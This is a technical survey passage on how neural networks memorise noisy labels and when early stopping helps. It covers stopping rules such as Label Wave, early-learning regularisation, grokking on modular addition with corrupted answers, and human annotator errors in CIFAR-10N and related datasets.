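| The same, random labels on some cats and dogs | 2 | About 10% | 100 to 440 | Little or no rise in most networks |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 10 | 40% | About 280 | Test error rises and stays high |
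| Network with two hidden layers on MNIST | 10 | 20% to 80% | 11 | Test accuracy falls by 12 to 66 points |

Baygorrea and Gomes, who reported the MNIST results, also tried training with a falling learning rate, with weight decay, or with stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam. Averaged over noise rates from 20% to 80%, the final network was still 38 to 40 percentage points less accurate than at its best epoch. With stochastic gradient descent, every run fitted at least 99.9% of its labels, so the networks had not stopped partway through memorisation. But these networks are shallow, and changing the recipe might help a deep network more.

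The training recipes do not clearly differ between the two sets of CIFAR-10 results either. Yuan and colleagues used random crops, momentum and cross-entropy (the extension of logistic loss to several classes), much as Boncoraglio and Zdeborová did in their second series of runs. One difference is that ResNet-18 was trained at a constant learning rate of 0.01.

The amount of conflict between labels seems the most likely cause. In the automobile experiments, every cat and dog had its true label, even when automobiles made up 80% of the training set, so raising that share added more labels to memorise without making the cat and dog labels conflict. The version with randomly labelled cats and dogs does have conflicting labels, but only for about 10% of the images.

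To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose that once a network has memorised its labels, half of the test images take the label of a similar training image. Wrong labels then cause errors on about 5% of test images if 10% of the labels are wrong, and on about 20% if 40% are. Random labels on automobiles cause almost no errors. In the MNIST runs, the loss of accuracy was 0.6 to 0.9 times the noise rate, so one half may be too low for a shallow network, though it may be too high for a deep network that has learned good features for the true classes.

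Yuan and colleagues also note that with little label noise, test error often keeps falling throughout training. The results on cats and dogs agree with this, as does the kernel result that stopping helps a given kernel only when the fraction of random labels is above a threshold.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová hypothesise more broadly that large, deep image classifiers with competitive accuracy do not benefit from early stopping, even when many labels are random. The ResNet-18 result is hard to reconcile with this, unless its accuracy of about 80% is too low to count as competitive. The experiments also differ in the number of classes, so the noise rate may not be the only cause of the different results. Training the same large networks with 40% of the cats and dogs mislabelled would help to separate the effect of the noise rate from that of the number of classes.

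### Stopping when predictions are most stable

Yuan and colleagues proposed a stopping rule called Label Wave, which needs neither clean labels nor a validation set. After each epoch, it counts the training images whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch. It averages this count over the last few epochs and selects the network at the average's first minimum. Recognising a minimum takes a few more epochs of training, so the procedure saves the weights each time the average reaches a new low.

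At first the network learns patterns that many images share, so its predictions settle and the count falls. When it starts to fit wrong labels, each correction also disturbs the predictions on similar images. In the ResNet-18 experiment, more than half of the correctly labelled images no longer kept the right prediction for eight epochs in a row. The count therefore rises at about the same time as the test error. Much later it falls again as the network settles on each image's label, so the rule uses the first minimum rather than the lowest value of the whole run.

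On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, Label Wave reached a test accuracy of 81.6%, compared with 81.8% at the best epoch. Yuan and colleagues compared this with the usual method of holding out part of the noisy training data and stopping when accuracy on it peaks:

| Stopping rule | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold out 5% of the training data | 80.3% | 49.7% |
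| Hold out 10% | 79.9% | 48.4% |
| Hold out 20% | 78.9% | 46.0% |
| Hold out 30% | 77.4% | 43.7% |
| Label Wave | 81.6% | 51.0% |
| Best epoch, chosen with clean test labels | 81.8% | 51.1% |

Much of the advantage comes from training on more images. Holding out 30% of the data gives a more reliable estimate of the best epoch than holding out 5%, but the resulting network is worse. Yuan and colleagues also compared the count of changed predictions with validation on subsets of the same size, from 250 to 16,000 images. The count ranked the epochs more accurately, so the signal itself seems to help too.

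The Label Wave rule came within one percentage point of the best epoch at noise rates from 10% to 80% and with seven architectures. Very small differences deserve some caution, because in two of the published comparisons the rule scored higher than the supposed best epoch, which cannot happen if both figures come from the same runs.

Other choices changed accuracy by much more than a few tenths of a point. Without augmentation or batch normalisation (which rescales the signals inside the network), Label Wave selected a network with 66.8% accuracy. Adding both raised this to 81.6%, and adding two further regularisers, dropout and mixup (training on blends of two images), raised it to 83.7%.

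Label Wave assumes that predictions become less stable for a period during training. Yuan and colleagues say that the method does not apply when there is very little noise or when strong regularisation prevents this period, and that stopping may then be unnecessary. Double descent would be another difficulty. In the example with two groups of weights, a rule that always takes the first minimum would miss the later, better one.

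### Noisy validation labels and information measures

Baygorrea and Gomes independently tested Label Wave alongside noisy validation and their own rule, which stops training when the average "statistical complexity" of the network's predictions on the training set is highest. A prediction's statistical complexity is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1: the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, which measures uncertainty, and a measure of how far those probabilities are from uniform. The product is zero when the probabilities are uniform or the prediction is certain, and it peaks in between.

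The table shows how many percentage points test accuracy is below its value at the best epoch. These are the same MNIST networks as before, with wrong labels spread evenly over the classes.

| Stopping rule | 20% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise | 80% noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final epoch | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Training loss stops improving | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 65.1 |
| Peak of average complexity | 0.2 | 0.4 | 31.0 | 60.0 |
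| 500 noisy validation labels | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| 5,000 noisy validation labels | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Label Wave, no averaging over epochs | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The complexity rule fails at high noise because it depends on the network's confidence. Before memorisation, the probability a network assigns to the true class should be close to the fraction of correct labels, which is 0.8 at 20% noise and 0.2 at 80% noise. At noise rates of 40% and above, average complexity peaked when the network's average confidence was about 0.6. With 60% or 80% noise, the network becomes that confident only by memorising labels. At 80% noise, complexity peaked at about epoch 32, but test accuracy had been highest at epoch 3.

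The type of noise also matters. When each wrong label was always the next digit up, complexity usually peaked after a single epoch. The rule then lost 4.7 points on average, compared with 0.9 for Label Wave and 0.7 for stopping based on 1,000 noisy validation labels. On clean data, Label Wave lost 0.5 points, while training to the final epoch lost only 0.2, so a stopping rule can hurt slightly when there is no noise.

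Even when the errors do not depend on the image, agreement with noisy validation labels is a weak guide to true accuracy if most labels are wrong. With ten classes and 80% noise, a gain of 10 points in true accuracy raises agreement by only 1.1 points. The standard error of the agreement rate is about 1.7 points with 500 validation images and about 0.5 with 5,000, which explains why the larger set does better. At 40% noise, the same gain in accuracy raises agreement by 5.6 points, so even 500 images are enough.

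Baygorrea and Gomes also measured memorisation directly, using the mutual information between a network's prediction and the training label, given the true class. If the network has learned only the true classes, knowing that an image of a 3 is labelled 7 doesn't help predict the network's output. A positive value on the training set means that the network has responded to individual labels. On new images with freshly drawn noisy labels, the measure stayed near zero, as expected. But calculating it requires the true labels, so it can't help anyone decide when to stop.

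All of these tests used a single small architecture on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Tests on larger networks also support Label Wave, whereas the complexity rule fails even on simple ones.

### Stopping some layers before others

A single stopping time may not suit every layer of a deep network. In *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021), Bai, Yang and colleagues found that the later layers are much more sensitive to wrong labels than the earlier ones. If training stops for the whole network as soon as wrong labels begin to harm the later layers, the earlier layers may not have finished learning useful features.

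Their method, progressive early stopping, first trains the whole network for as long as suits the early layers. It then fixes those layers and trains the later ones again for fewer epochs, working towards the output. This addresses the same problem as the example with two groups of weights, but it gives each part its own training time instead of its own learning rate. It also requires choosing where to divide the network and how long to train each part.

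### Regularising towards early predictions

Liu and colleagues, whose linear classifier showed how clean examples lose control of the gradient, used that analysis to design a method that keeps the network from memorising even when training continues. Early-learning regularisation stores a target t for each training example, which is a running average of the network's past class probabilities p for that example. To the usual loss it adds

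(λ/n) Σ log(1 − p·t),

where λ sets the strength. This term falls as the current prediction moves closer to the target. Since the network usually predicts the true class early on, even for many mislabelled images, the targets tend to favour the true class.

A two-class case shows how the regulariser changes the gradient. Suppose that both the current prediction and the target give the true class a probability of 0.9. Under ordinary training, a clean example pushes the output for the true class up with strength 0.1, and a mislabelled one pushes it down with strength 0.9. The regulariser adds an upward push of 0.4λ to both. With λ = 2.25, the clean example's upward push rises to 1 and the mislabelled example's net push falls to 0. The regulariser therefore restores the influence of examples the network has already learned and cancels the influence of wrong labels.

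The method cannot tell a correct early prediction from an incorrect one, so it can also preserve the network's early mistakes.

Liu and colleagues compared it with ordinary cross-entropy training using ResNet-34 and symmetric noise:

| Noise setting | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, regularised | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, regularised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 87.0% | 91.2% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
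| 40% | 81.9% | 89.2% | 48.2% | 68.3% |
| 60% | 74.1% | 86.1% | 37.4% | 59.3% |
| 80% | 53.8% | 73.9% | 18.1% | 29.8% |

Yuan and colleagues compare early-learning regularisation with early stopping more directly, because they ran both methods themselves. On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, ordinary training reached 81.8% accuracy at its best epoch. With early-learning regularisation, the network that Label Wave selected reached 90.5%. Even with a perfectly chosen stopping time, ordinary training would therefore have been almost nine points behind. Stopping early keeps a network from memorising most of the wrong labels, but it also ends learning from the correct ones, which the regularised network can keep learning from.

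Published comparisons between such methods can hide how hard it is to choose when to stop. Liu and colleagues also tested a stronger version, ELR+, which uses two networks, averages their weights over time and adds mixup. At 80% noise on CIFAR-10, it scored 91.1% when they used a separate validation set to choose the network. Its main competitor, DivideMix, had a published score of 93.2%, which was its highest accuracy at any point in training. ELR+ scored 93.3% by that measure, so the whole gap came from how the epoch was chosen.

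### Using the early phase to find wrong labels

Losses early in training can also reveal which labels are wrong, as Li and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. How well this works also depends on timing. In the MNIST experiments of Baygorrea and Gomes at 80% noise, a randomly chosen corrupted example had a larger average loss over the first ten epochs than a randomly chosen clean one 98% of the time. Averaged over the first 50 epochs, the figure fell to 72%, because the network had memorised many of the wrong labels by then.

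In *ChronoSelect*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) try to avoid choosing a single moment by using each example's whole training history. Their method keeps four running averages of the predictions for each example, weighted towards different periods of training. If the loss against the given label falls steadily from the oldest average to the newest, the method treats the label as usable. It trains normally on these examples if two differently altered versions of the image also receive consistent predictions, and more cautiously if not. For the remaining examples, it ignores the label and trains two networks to agree with each other.

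The loss on a corrupted label can also fall steadily as the network memorises it, so the method has to exclude corrupted labels before the network has trained on them for long.

On 50 classes of WebVision, a collection of web images with many wrong labels, ChronoSelect reached 80.3% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for early-learning regularisation and 77.8% for ELR+. Liu and colleagues published the last two figures in 2020, so differences in training may account for part of the gain. On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues reported that ChronoSelect was more accurate than DivideMix at 20% and 50% symmetric noise, but slightly less accurate at 80% (58.8% against 59.7%).

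## Modular arithmetic: corrupted labels fitted first

Networks trained on images usually learn the true classes before they memorise wrong labels. On some arithmetic tasks, they instead fit all the training labels first, the corrupted ones slightly before the clean ones, and start to predict new answers correctly only much later. Liu and Lu studied this case in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*.

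Liu and Lu's main task is addition modulo 113. The network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and 112 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by 113, so 100 and 50 give 37. There are 12,769 pairs and 113 possible answers, or classes. Liu and Lu trained on half of the pairs, after replacing a fraction α of the answers with random ones that were always wrong, so α is the noise rate.

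The network has one hidden layer of up to 4,097 units. Its input is a one-hot code with 113 entries for a and 113 for b, where one entry in each group is 1 and the rest are 0. Training minimised cross-entropy for 200,000 steps, each using the whole training set.

Early in training, accuracy rose sooner on the corrupted labels than on the clean ones. The difference in speed was not drastic, but the order was the same with all four optimisers tested, and the gap was larger at lower noise rates. The network was memorising the corrupted labels, since a network that ignored them would match fewer than 1% by chance.

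### No similar examples with the right answer

A one-hot code makes 5 no more similar to 6 than to 90. The codes of two different pairs overlap only if the pairs have the same a or the same b, and then their correct answers differ, since changing one number changes the sum. The theorem of Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak relies on corrupted examples having near-duplicates with the right answer. Here, none of the clean examples most similar to a corrupted one has its correct answer.

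The argument from cancelling gradients also fails at the start, because it depends on members of a class having similar gradients, and two pairs with the same correct answer have no active switch in common.

### Why the corrupted labels get a head start

Liu and Lu explain the order by comparing how much one step lowers the loss per example in each subset. Let g_c and g_n be the summed gradients of the n_c clean and n_n corrupted examples. The full gradient is g_c + g_n, so for a small step the decreases per example are proportional to

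s_c = (‖g_c‖² + g_c·g_n)/n_c and s_n = (‖g_n‖² + g_c·g_n)/n_n.

The model learns a subset quickly if that subset's gradient aligns well with the full gradient. The paper reports that the dot product of the two subsets' gradients, g_c·g_n, was negative at the start of training, so the subsets partly conflicted, but the learning speeds for both were positive. It argues that a small corrupted subset can still receive the larger push per example.

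The corrupted subset can be fitted faster than the clean one, but its small size alone does not cause this. Suppose there are 900 clean and 100 corrupted examples, each with a gradient of length 1 that is orthogonal to the others in its subset, and that the subsets' summed gradients have a dot product g_c·g_n of −50. The clean speed is then (900 − 50)/900, or 0.94, and the corrupted speed is (100 − 50)/100, or 0.5. The conflict slows each corrupted example more because the same −50 is divided among fewer examples. For the corrupted subset to be fitted faster, its gradients must reinforce one another more than the clean gradients do.

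*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-written by Liu and Lu, gives a reason for this. Two examples with the same label speed up each other's learning, especially if they share an input number. Clean examples that share a number never have the same label, but an example with a random wrong label often has the same label as one it shares a number with. If the training set contains all pairs and the new labels are drawn from all 113 answers, a corrupted example has on average 2(1 − 1/113) such matches, or 1.98. A clean example has α times as many, where α is the fraction of labels that are random, so it has about 0.2 when α is 10%.

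The kernel of Du and colleagues, which covers only the hidden weights, turns this into a rough estimate of the speeds. Under this kernel, two pairs that share one number are a third as similar as a pair is to itself, and pairs that share none have similarity zero. While all 113 answers are still equally likely, training on one example helps fit another with the same label in proportion to 112/113, and hinders fitting one with a different label in proportion to 1/113.

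With half of all pairs in the training set, each example shares a number with about 112 others. At 10% noise, about 101 of these are clean. These clean examples slow a clean example by 101/(3 × 113), or 0.30, compared with the 0.99 it contributes to its own learning. For a corrupted example, the helpful and harmful effects of the others nearly cancel, so its loss initially falls about 1.4 times as fast as a clean example's. The ratio falls to 1.3 at 30% noise and 1.07 at 80%, consistent with the larger gap Liu and Lu saw at low noise rates.

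Wang and colleagues tested the explanation by generating the wrong answers with a formula in which, as in addition, changing only a or only b always changes the answer. Matches then occur only between a clean and a corrupted example, so the smaller subset should have more matches per example and be learned faster. As predicted, the loss fell first on the corrupted examples when they were the minority, and first on the clean ones when more than half of the labels were corrupted. The order therefore depends on how labels coincide among overlapping inputs, and random noise is not inherently easier to fit.

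### The check on MNIST

Liu and Lu also trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST, again using the whole training set at every step, to see whether the same order appears outside arithmetic.

| Noise rate | Epoch | Accuracy on corrupted labels | Accuracy on clean labels | Expected corrupted accuracy if the network ignores those labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1 | 10.87% | 2.86% | 10.79% |
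| 5% | 2 | 6.47% | 46.29% | 5.97% |
| 20% | 1 | 10.75% | 2.89% | 10.79% |
| 20% | 2 | 5.71% | 48.09% | 5.77% |

They read the first epoch as an early advantage for corrupted labels, but the last column suggests there was none. A network that gives the true class with probability q and ignores the individual wrong labels will match a corrupted label with probability (1 − q)/9, because each corrupted label is one of nine wrong classes. The measured accuracies all differ from this value by no more than about half a percentage point, roughly the sampling error at 5% noise. Baygorrea and Gomes define a similar chance level for their own measure of memorisation.

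With full-batch training, one epoch is a single step. After the first step, the network classified clean images less accurately than guessing would, so it matched corrupted labels slightly more than 10% of the time. By the second step it was already learning the digits. The MNIST experiment shows that accuracy can briefly be higher on corrupted labels than on clean ones, but it gives no evidence that the network had memorised any corrupted labels, so it does not extend the arithmetic result to images.

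### The rule appears after interpolation

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named a delayed kind of generalisation "grokking". Networks trained on small datasets generated by simple algorithms sometimes went from chance to perfect accuracy on new examples well after they had overfitted the training set. With smaller training sets, the networks needed more training to generalise.

The delay also occurs when some labels are wrong. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks with 256 hidden units to add modulo 97, using 30% of the possible pairs. When the networks first reached 99% training accuracy, their test accuracy was at most 0.1% at every noise rate from 0% to 30%. With 5% of the labels corrupted, test accuracy later rose to 92.7%, so stopping once the network fitted its training data would have prevented this improvement.

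An accuracy of 0.1% is well below the 1% expected from guessing, probably because the network relies on training examples that share a number with the new pair. Without noise, none of those examples has the new pair's answer, so a network that relies on them will be wrong nearly every time.

In Liu and Lu's experiments, networks learned the rule sooner at lower noise rates. Stronger weight decay also made them learn it sooner with AdamW (Adam with a separate weight-decay step) and the Muon optimiser, but had no clear effect with ordinary Adam. Among networks large enough to fit all the labels, larger ones generally had higher test accuracy, although with some activation functions accuracy stopped improving beyond a certain size.

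### Recovering the rule from the weights

A network can do modular addition with waves. Suppose a hidden unit's weights for a, for b and for the possible answers k are

cos(2πωa/P + φ_a), cos(2πωb/P + φ_b) and cos(2πωk/P + φ_a + φ_b),

where P is the modulus and ω is a whole-number frequency. If the unit squares the sum of its two input weights, its output for answer k includes a multiple of

cos(2πω(a + b − k)/P).

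This term is largest when k is the correct answer. The unit's other terms cancel in a wide network because they depend on the phases φ_a and φ_b, which vary from unit to unit. Adding units with many different frequencies leaves a sharp peak at the correct answer.

Liu and Lu used this known solution to separate the rule from the memorised labels. Their method, frequency filtration, finds the strongest frequency in each hidden unit's output weights and keeps only that frequency in all three sets of weights. In wide networks trained with 80% of the labels corrupted, it raised test accuracy from a low level to nearly 100%. A network built from the discarded frequencies still fitted many of the corrupted labels but performed poorly on new pairs. The trained network had therefore learned the rule, but the parts of its weights that fitted the wrong labels interfered with its predictions on new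 pairs.

Correct labels on 20% of examples are enough, even though a corrupted example has no similar examples with the right answer, because each wave draws on the whole training set. Wang and colleagues calculated that, for small weights, random labels on a fraction α of examples multiply the average gradient towards the rule by 1 − α and add an error that averages zero. Correct labels can therefore outweigh random ones across the whole addition table, though not among similar inputs.

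Filtering brings in knowledge of the task, so one might suspect that it puts the rule there. Swaroop tested a stronger version, which reads each unit's frequency and phases from the trained weights and replaces the weights with ideal waves. Applied to random weights, it gave about 1% accuracy, so the waves alone do not supply the answer. Applied to trained networks, it gave:

| Noise rate | Test accuracy when the training set is first fitted | The same weights replaced by waves | Final test accuracy | Final weights replaced by waves |
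| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.00% | 85.2% | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 84.0% | 55.2% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 0.04% | 78.0% | 5.2% | 98.5% |
| 30% | 0.10% | 67.6% | 0.4% | 95.8% |

Much of the rule is thus already in the weights when the network first fits its labels. Stopping at that point prevents the later improvement in the network's own predictions, but a method designed for periodic tasks can still recover much of the rule from the weights. No comparable method exists for ordinary photographs.

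Liu and Lu also tried removing whole hidden units, using a measure of their strength that doesn't rely on assumptions about waves. This improved test accuracy much less than filtering did, because many units contained parts of both the rule and the memorised noise. In a Transformer, the architecture behind large language models, keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in the output layer lowered accuracy on the corrupted labels from 100% to 36.8% and raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8%.

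### Regularisation can remove the memorised labels

Instead of filtering a network afterwards, one can make memorisation more costly during training. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained networks with 500 hidden units and squared loss on addition modulo 97. In one series of runs, they used half of the pairs and gave 35% of these a random label, of which about 1 in 97 was right by chance. The result depended on the strength of weight decay:

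| Weight decay | Training labels fitted | Test accuracy | Prediction on corrupted examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nearly all | Near 100% | The corrupted label |
| 5 | Between 70% and 90% | Near 100% | Sometimes the corrupted label, otherwise the true answer |
| 15 | About 65% | Near 100% | The true answer |
| 20 | Falls to chance | Reaches 100%, then falls to chance | None that is reliable |

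With a weight decay of 15, the network ends up predicting the true answers on its mislabelled training examples. Early stopping is supposed to produce the same result, but here the network reaches it by training for longer. Doshi and colleagues describe two stages of training with regularisation. The network first fits all its labels and learns the rule, and then it unlearns the corrupted labels, so training accuracy drops to roughly the fraction of labels that are correct.

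Without weight decay, some hidden units had periodic weights and others did not. Removing the non-periodic units lowered accuracy on the corrupted labels while test accuracy stayed high, and removing the periodic ones first had the opposite effect. Weight decay and dropout each turned most of the non-periodic units into periodic ones. Batch normalisation left both kinds in place but reduced the output of the non-periodic ones. The two kinds separated more cleanly than in Liu and Lu's networks, possibly because these networks used squaring units, while Liu and Lu mostly used ReLU units.

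Doshi and colleagues found that smaller batches also helped networks recover true answers, even without other regularisation. Liu and Lu suggest that small batches should also weaken the tendency to fit corrupted labels first, because a step that helps fit the wrong labels in one batch seldom helps fit those in the next.

The loss also matters. Doshi and colleagues needed much more regularisation with cross-entropy, and only a narrow range of weight decay made the network ignore the corrupted labels. Wang and colleagues saw a similar progression with cross-entropy and 10% random labels. Without weight decay, the network fitted everything and scored zero on new pairs. With a little weight decay, it learned the rule but still fitted the corrupted labels. With more, it learned the rule without fitting them, and with still more it learned nothing.

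When weight decay is too strong, the stopping time matters again. In the last row of the table, the network learns the rule and ignores the corrupted labels, but its weights then keep shrinking until it can no longer do either task. Stopping helps in this case if it happens after the network learns the rule and before the weights collapse.

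## Errors that follow a pattern: human annotators and weaker models

The networks that learned modular addition fitted corrupted labels early because of how labels coincided among overlapping inputs. Something similar can happen on ordinary data when the errors depend on the input. In most of the cases so far, the corruption was random, so wrong labels on similar examples largely cancelled out. But human and model labellers tend to repeat a mistake on similar inputs. These repeated mistakes reinforce one another, so gradient descent can learn them as early as the true rule.

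### When the wrong labels agree

Take the cluster of ten examples again, all from class +1 and with a similarity of 0.99, but suppose that seven of them now have the label −1. They might be huskies photographed in snow, which a labeller took for wolves. The average label is −0.4, and the output on each of the three clean examples is

−0.4(1 − exp(−9.91t)) + 1.4(1 − exp(−0.01t)).

By t = 0.46 the model has fitted 99% of the average and predicts the wrong class on all ten examples, including the three with correct labels. From about t = 34 it predicts +1 on those three because it has memorised them as exceptions. For a new input that is equally similar to all ten, it predicts the wrong class throughout training.

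If a fraction p of a cluster's labels are flipped, the cluster's fast direction contains a fraction p of the corruption's squared length. The total number of errors therefore matters less than where they fall. Suppose a dataset has five such clusters, far apart from one another, and ten of its 50 labels are wrong:

| Where the ten wrong labels are | Training examples given their true class early on | At convergence |
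| --- | --- | --- |
| Two in each cluster | 50 | 40 |
| Seven in one cluster, one in each of three others | 40 | 40 |
| All ten in one cluster | 40 | 40 |

The noise rate is 20% in every row, but early stopping helps only in the first.

No other training method can reliably repair a region where most labels are wrong, unless it has additional information. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this using the relative signal, which is how strongly the noisy labels favour the true class compared with how strongly perfect labels would. The relative signal is zero wherever the most common noisy label is wrong. Suppose there are N classes and the relative signal may be zero or very weak on a fraction ε of inputs. Then, for any learning method, there is a problem of this kind on which its expected error exceeds the best possible by at least ε(N − 1)/N, plus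 a term that shrinks as the training set grows. With two classes and one bad cluster in five, the first term is 10 percentage points.

They also proved that minimising the number of errors on the noisy labels, as if they were all correct, comes close to this limit when the model class is simple enough and contains the best predictor of the noisy labels. In practice, they trained a linear classifier on image features that another network had learned without labels, so annotators' mistakes could not distort the features. The classifier achieved the best results at the time on the human-labelled datasets described below.

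The location of the errors also matters in less extreme cases. According to *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022), errors do the most damage when they create a new class boundary far from the true one. Such errors can lower accuracy significantly even at noise rates that would be harmless if the errors were random.

### How people mislabel images

For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues studied real mistakes by paying Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to relabel the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 training images. The original labels are almost all correct, so the researchers could check every answer against them.

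In CIFAR-10N, three workers labelled each of the 50,000 images. About 18% of individual workers' labels were wrong, and a majority vote reduced this to 9.0%. A deliberately difficult version, "worst", uses a wrong label whenever any worker gave one, so 40.2% of its labels are wrong. CIFAR-100N has one worker's label for each image, and 40.2% of these are also wrong.

The mistakes are far from uniform. Workers often confused trucks with cars, and animals with other animals. In CIFAR-100N, the most common label for images of pine trees, shrews and streetcars was wrong, as in the cluster with seven wrong labels. A few of the labels counted as errors are defensible, such as "man" for a photograph of a man holding a flatfish.

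The errors also depend on the individual image. Wei and colleagues divided each CIFAR-10 class into five groups of similar images and found that workers' mistakes differed between groups by much more than chance would explain. In CIFAR-100N, they detected such differences in only about half of the classes.

However, much of the noise in human labels varies from one worker to the next. In CIFAR-10N, the three workers agreed on 60.3% of the images and were all correct on 59.8%, so all three chose the same wrong class for only about 0.5%. The noise that varies between workers should behave more like random corruption.

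### Human errors are easier to fit

For comparison, Wei and colleagues created synthetic labels with the same rate of confusion between every pair of classes, but chose the mislabelled images at random. ResNet-34 memorised wrong labels more easily when they came from people. (They counted an image as memorised once the network gave some class a probability above 95%.) Test accuracy after ordinary training was also lower with human errors:

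| Label set | Wrong labels | Test accuracy, human errors | Test accuracy, synthetic errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker per image | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100N | 40.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

With the original labels, accuracy was 92.9% on CIFAR-10 and 76.7% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, training on the majority-vote labels, only 9.0% of which were wrong, lowered accuracy by about 5 points, nearly as much as the 6 points lost with synthetic errors in 40.2% of the labels. On CIFAR-100N, the difference in accuracy between human and synthetic errors was within the variation between runs, perhaps because the human errors in many classes depended little on the image.

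Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, found direct evidence that networks learn patterns in labellers' mistakes. They trained ResNet-50 on half of Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs with many wrong labels, and tested how well it predicted the noisy labels of the other half. If the errors depended only on an image's true class, any classifier should have disagreed with at least about 38% of those labels. The network disagreed with only 16%, so it had learned to predict many of the mistakes on photographs it had never seen.

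Such predictions make memorisation harder to measure. Baygorrea and Gomes warn that their information measure may count learnable patterns in the errors as memorisation if the noise depends on the input.

Chen and colleagues then created input-dependent errors at chosen noise rates. They trained a network on clean data and averaged its predictions over all epochs. They then took the images with the highest average probability for a wrong class and relabelled each one as that class. Networks fitted these labels more easily than uniformly random ones at the same noise rate. Test accuracy peaked lower than with uniform noise, but fell less by the end of training. On MNIST, it started to fall very early.

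Patterned errors can thus reduce the benefit of early stopping. The network has already learned some of the mistakes by the time test accuracy peaks, so the peak is lower and accuracy falls less if training continues. These labels are an extreme case, though, because Chen and colleagues chose the images that a network is most likely to misclassify.

Experiments on mislabelled images from the web give similar evidence. *Generation and Analysis of Feature-Dependent Pseudo Noise for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that a network trained on the Red Mini-ImageNet dataset learned clean and corrupted examples together from the start, which did not happen under uniform noise.

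### What early stopping achieves on human labels

Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?*, trained networks on several such datasets with and without early stopping. For early stopping, they chose the epoch with the best accuracy on held-out images, using either noisy or correct labels. They trained on CIFAR-10H, which contains human labels for CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. In the ImageNet dataset they used, the labels came from other trained networks.

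| Training labels | Wrong labels | No early stopping | Stopping with noisy labels | Stopping with correct labels | Trained on correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 40.2% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 81.4% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-100N | 40.2% | 55.8% | 60.4% | 60.8% | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-10H, worst | 64.6% | 42.6% | 55.0% | 53.2% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet, labelled by models | 83.8% | 47.7% | 47.7% | 48.3% | 76.2% |

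Early stopping with noisy validation labels recovered half of the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10N, but only about a fifth on CIFAR-100N. The remaining loss includes the effects of having fewer correct labels and of any mistakes the network learned before stopping, but these figures don't show how much each contributes.

Correct validation labels hardly improved the result, even though they were also used to choose other training settings. Mistakes shared by the training and validation labels therefore did little harm to the choice of epoch. On CIFAR-10H, the noisy validation labels gave a slightly better result, but the difference was about as large as the variation between runs.

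On ImageNet, early stopping gave no benefit. The network may not have trained long enough to memorise many labels, or memorising them may have done little harm. The labels were also only partly systematic, because Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues sampled them at random from the class probabilities of the labelling networks.

Pretraining can make the early phase much cleaner. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, started with a vision transformer that had already learned from ImageNet and trained it further on human and synthetic labels. They compared the fraction of wrong labels among 5,000 training images with the fraction of labels that the network's predictions contradicted:

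| Training labels | Wrong labels | Contradicted after 2 epochs | Contradicted after 40 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, original | 0% | 1.1% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 8.3% | 9.1% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 39.4% | 39.5% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% uniform noise | 58.4% | 61.0% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100, original | 0% | 8.8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100N | 41.3% | 42.0% | 0% |

After two epochs, the network's predictions disagreed with almost exactly as many labels as were wrong, even when the errors came from human annotators. Its features probably already grouped most images by their true class, so the wrong labels were exceptions within each group. By epoch 40, the network had fit nearly all of the wrong labels.

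The totals are equal, but the network may have contradicted some correct labels and accepted some wrong ones. It contradicted 8.8% of the original CIFAR-100 labels, although none were wrong. If it contradicted correct labels at a similar rate on CIFAR-100N, it must already have accepted some wrong labels by epoch 2.

Li, Fan and colleagues also found traces of the true classes after memorisation. Their method flags an example if the pattern of weights its gradient would change most fits another class better than its label, ignoring the gradient's overall size. In the fully trained networks, it ranked a wrong label as more suspicious than a correct one 94% to 96% of the time on the "worst" labels, compared with about 75% when ranking by loss. It was weakest on errors between similar classes. On CIFAR-100N, it found 28% of the errors within a group of related classes and 54% of the others.

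### Wrong answers in language-model training

Language models can also go through an early phase in which they give the true answers to training examples that have wrong labels. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained models on four-digit addition, with wrong answers for some of the sums. It separately measured how often the models were right on the correctly labelled sums, how often they repeated the wrong labels, and how often they gave the true answers to the mislabelled sums.

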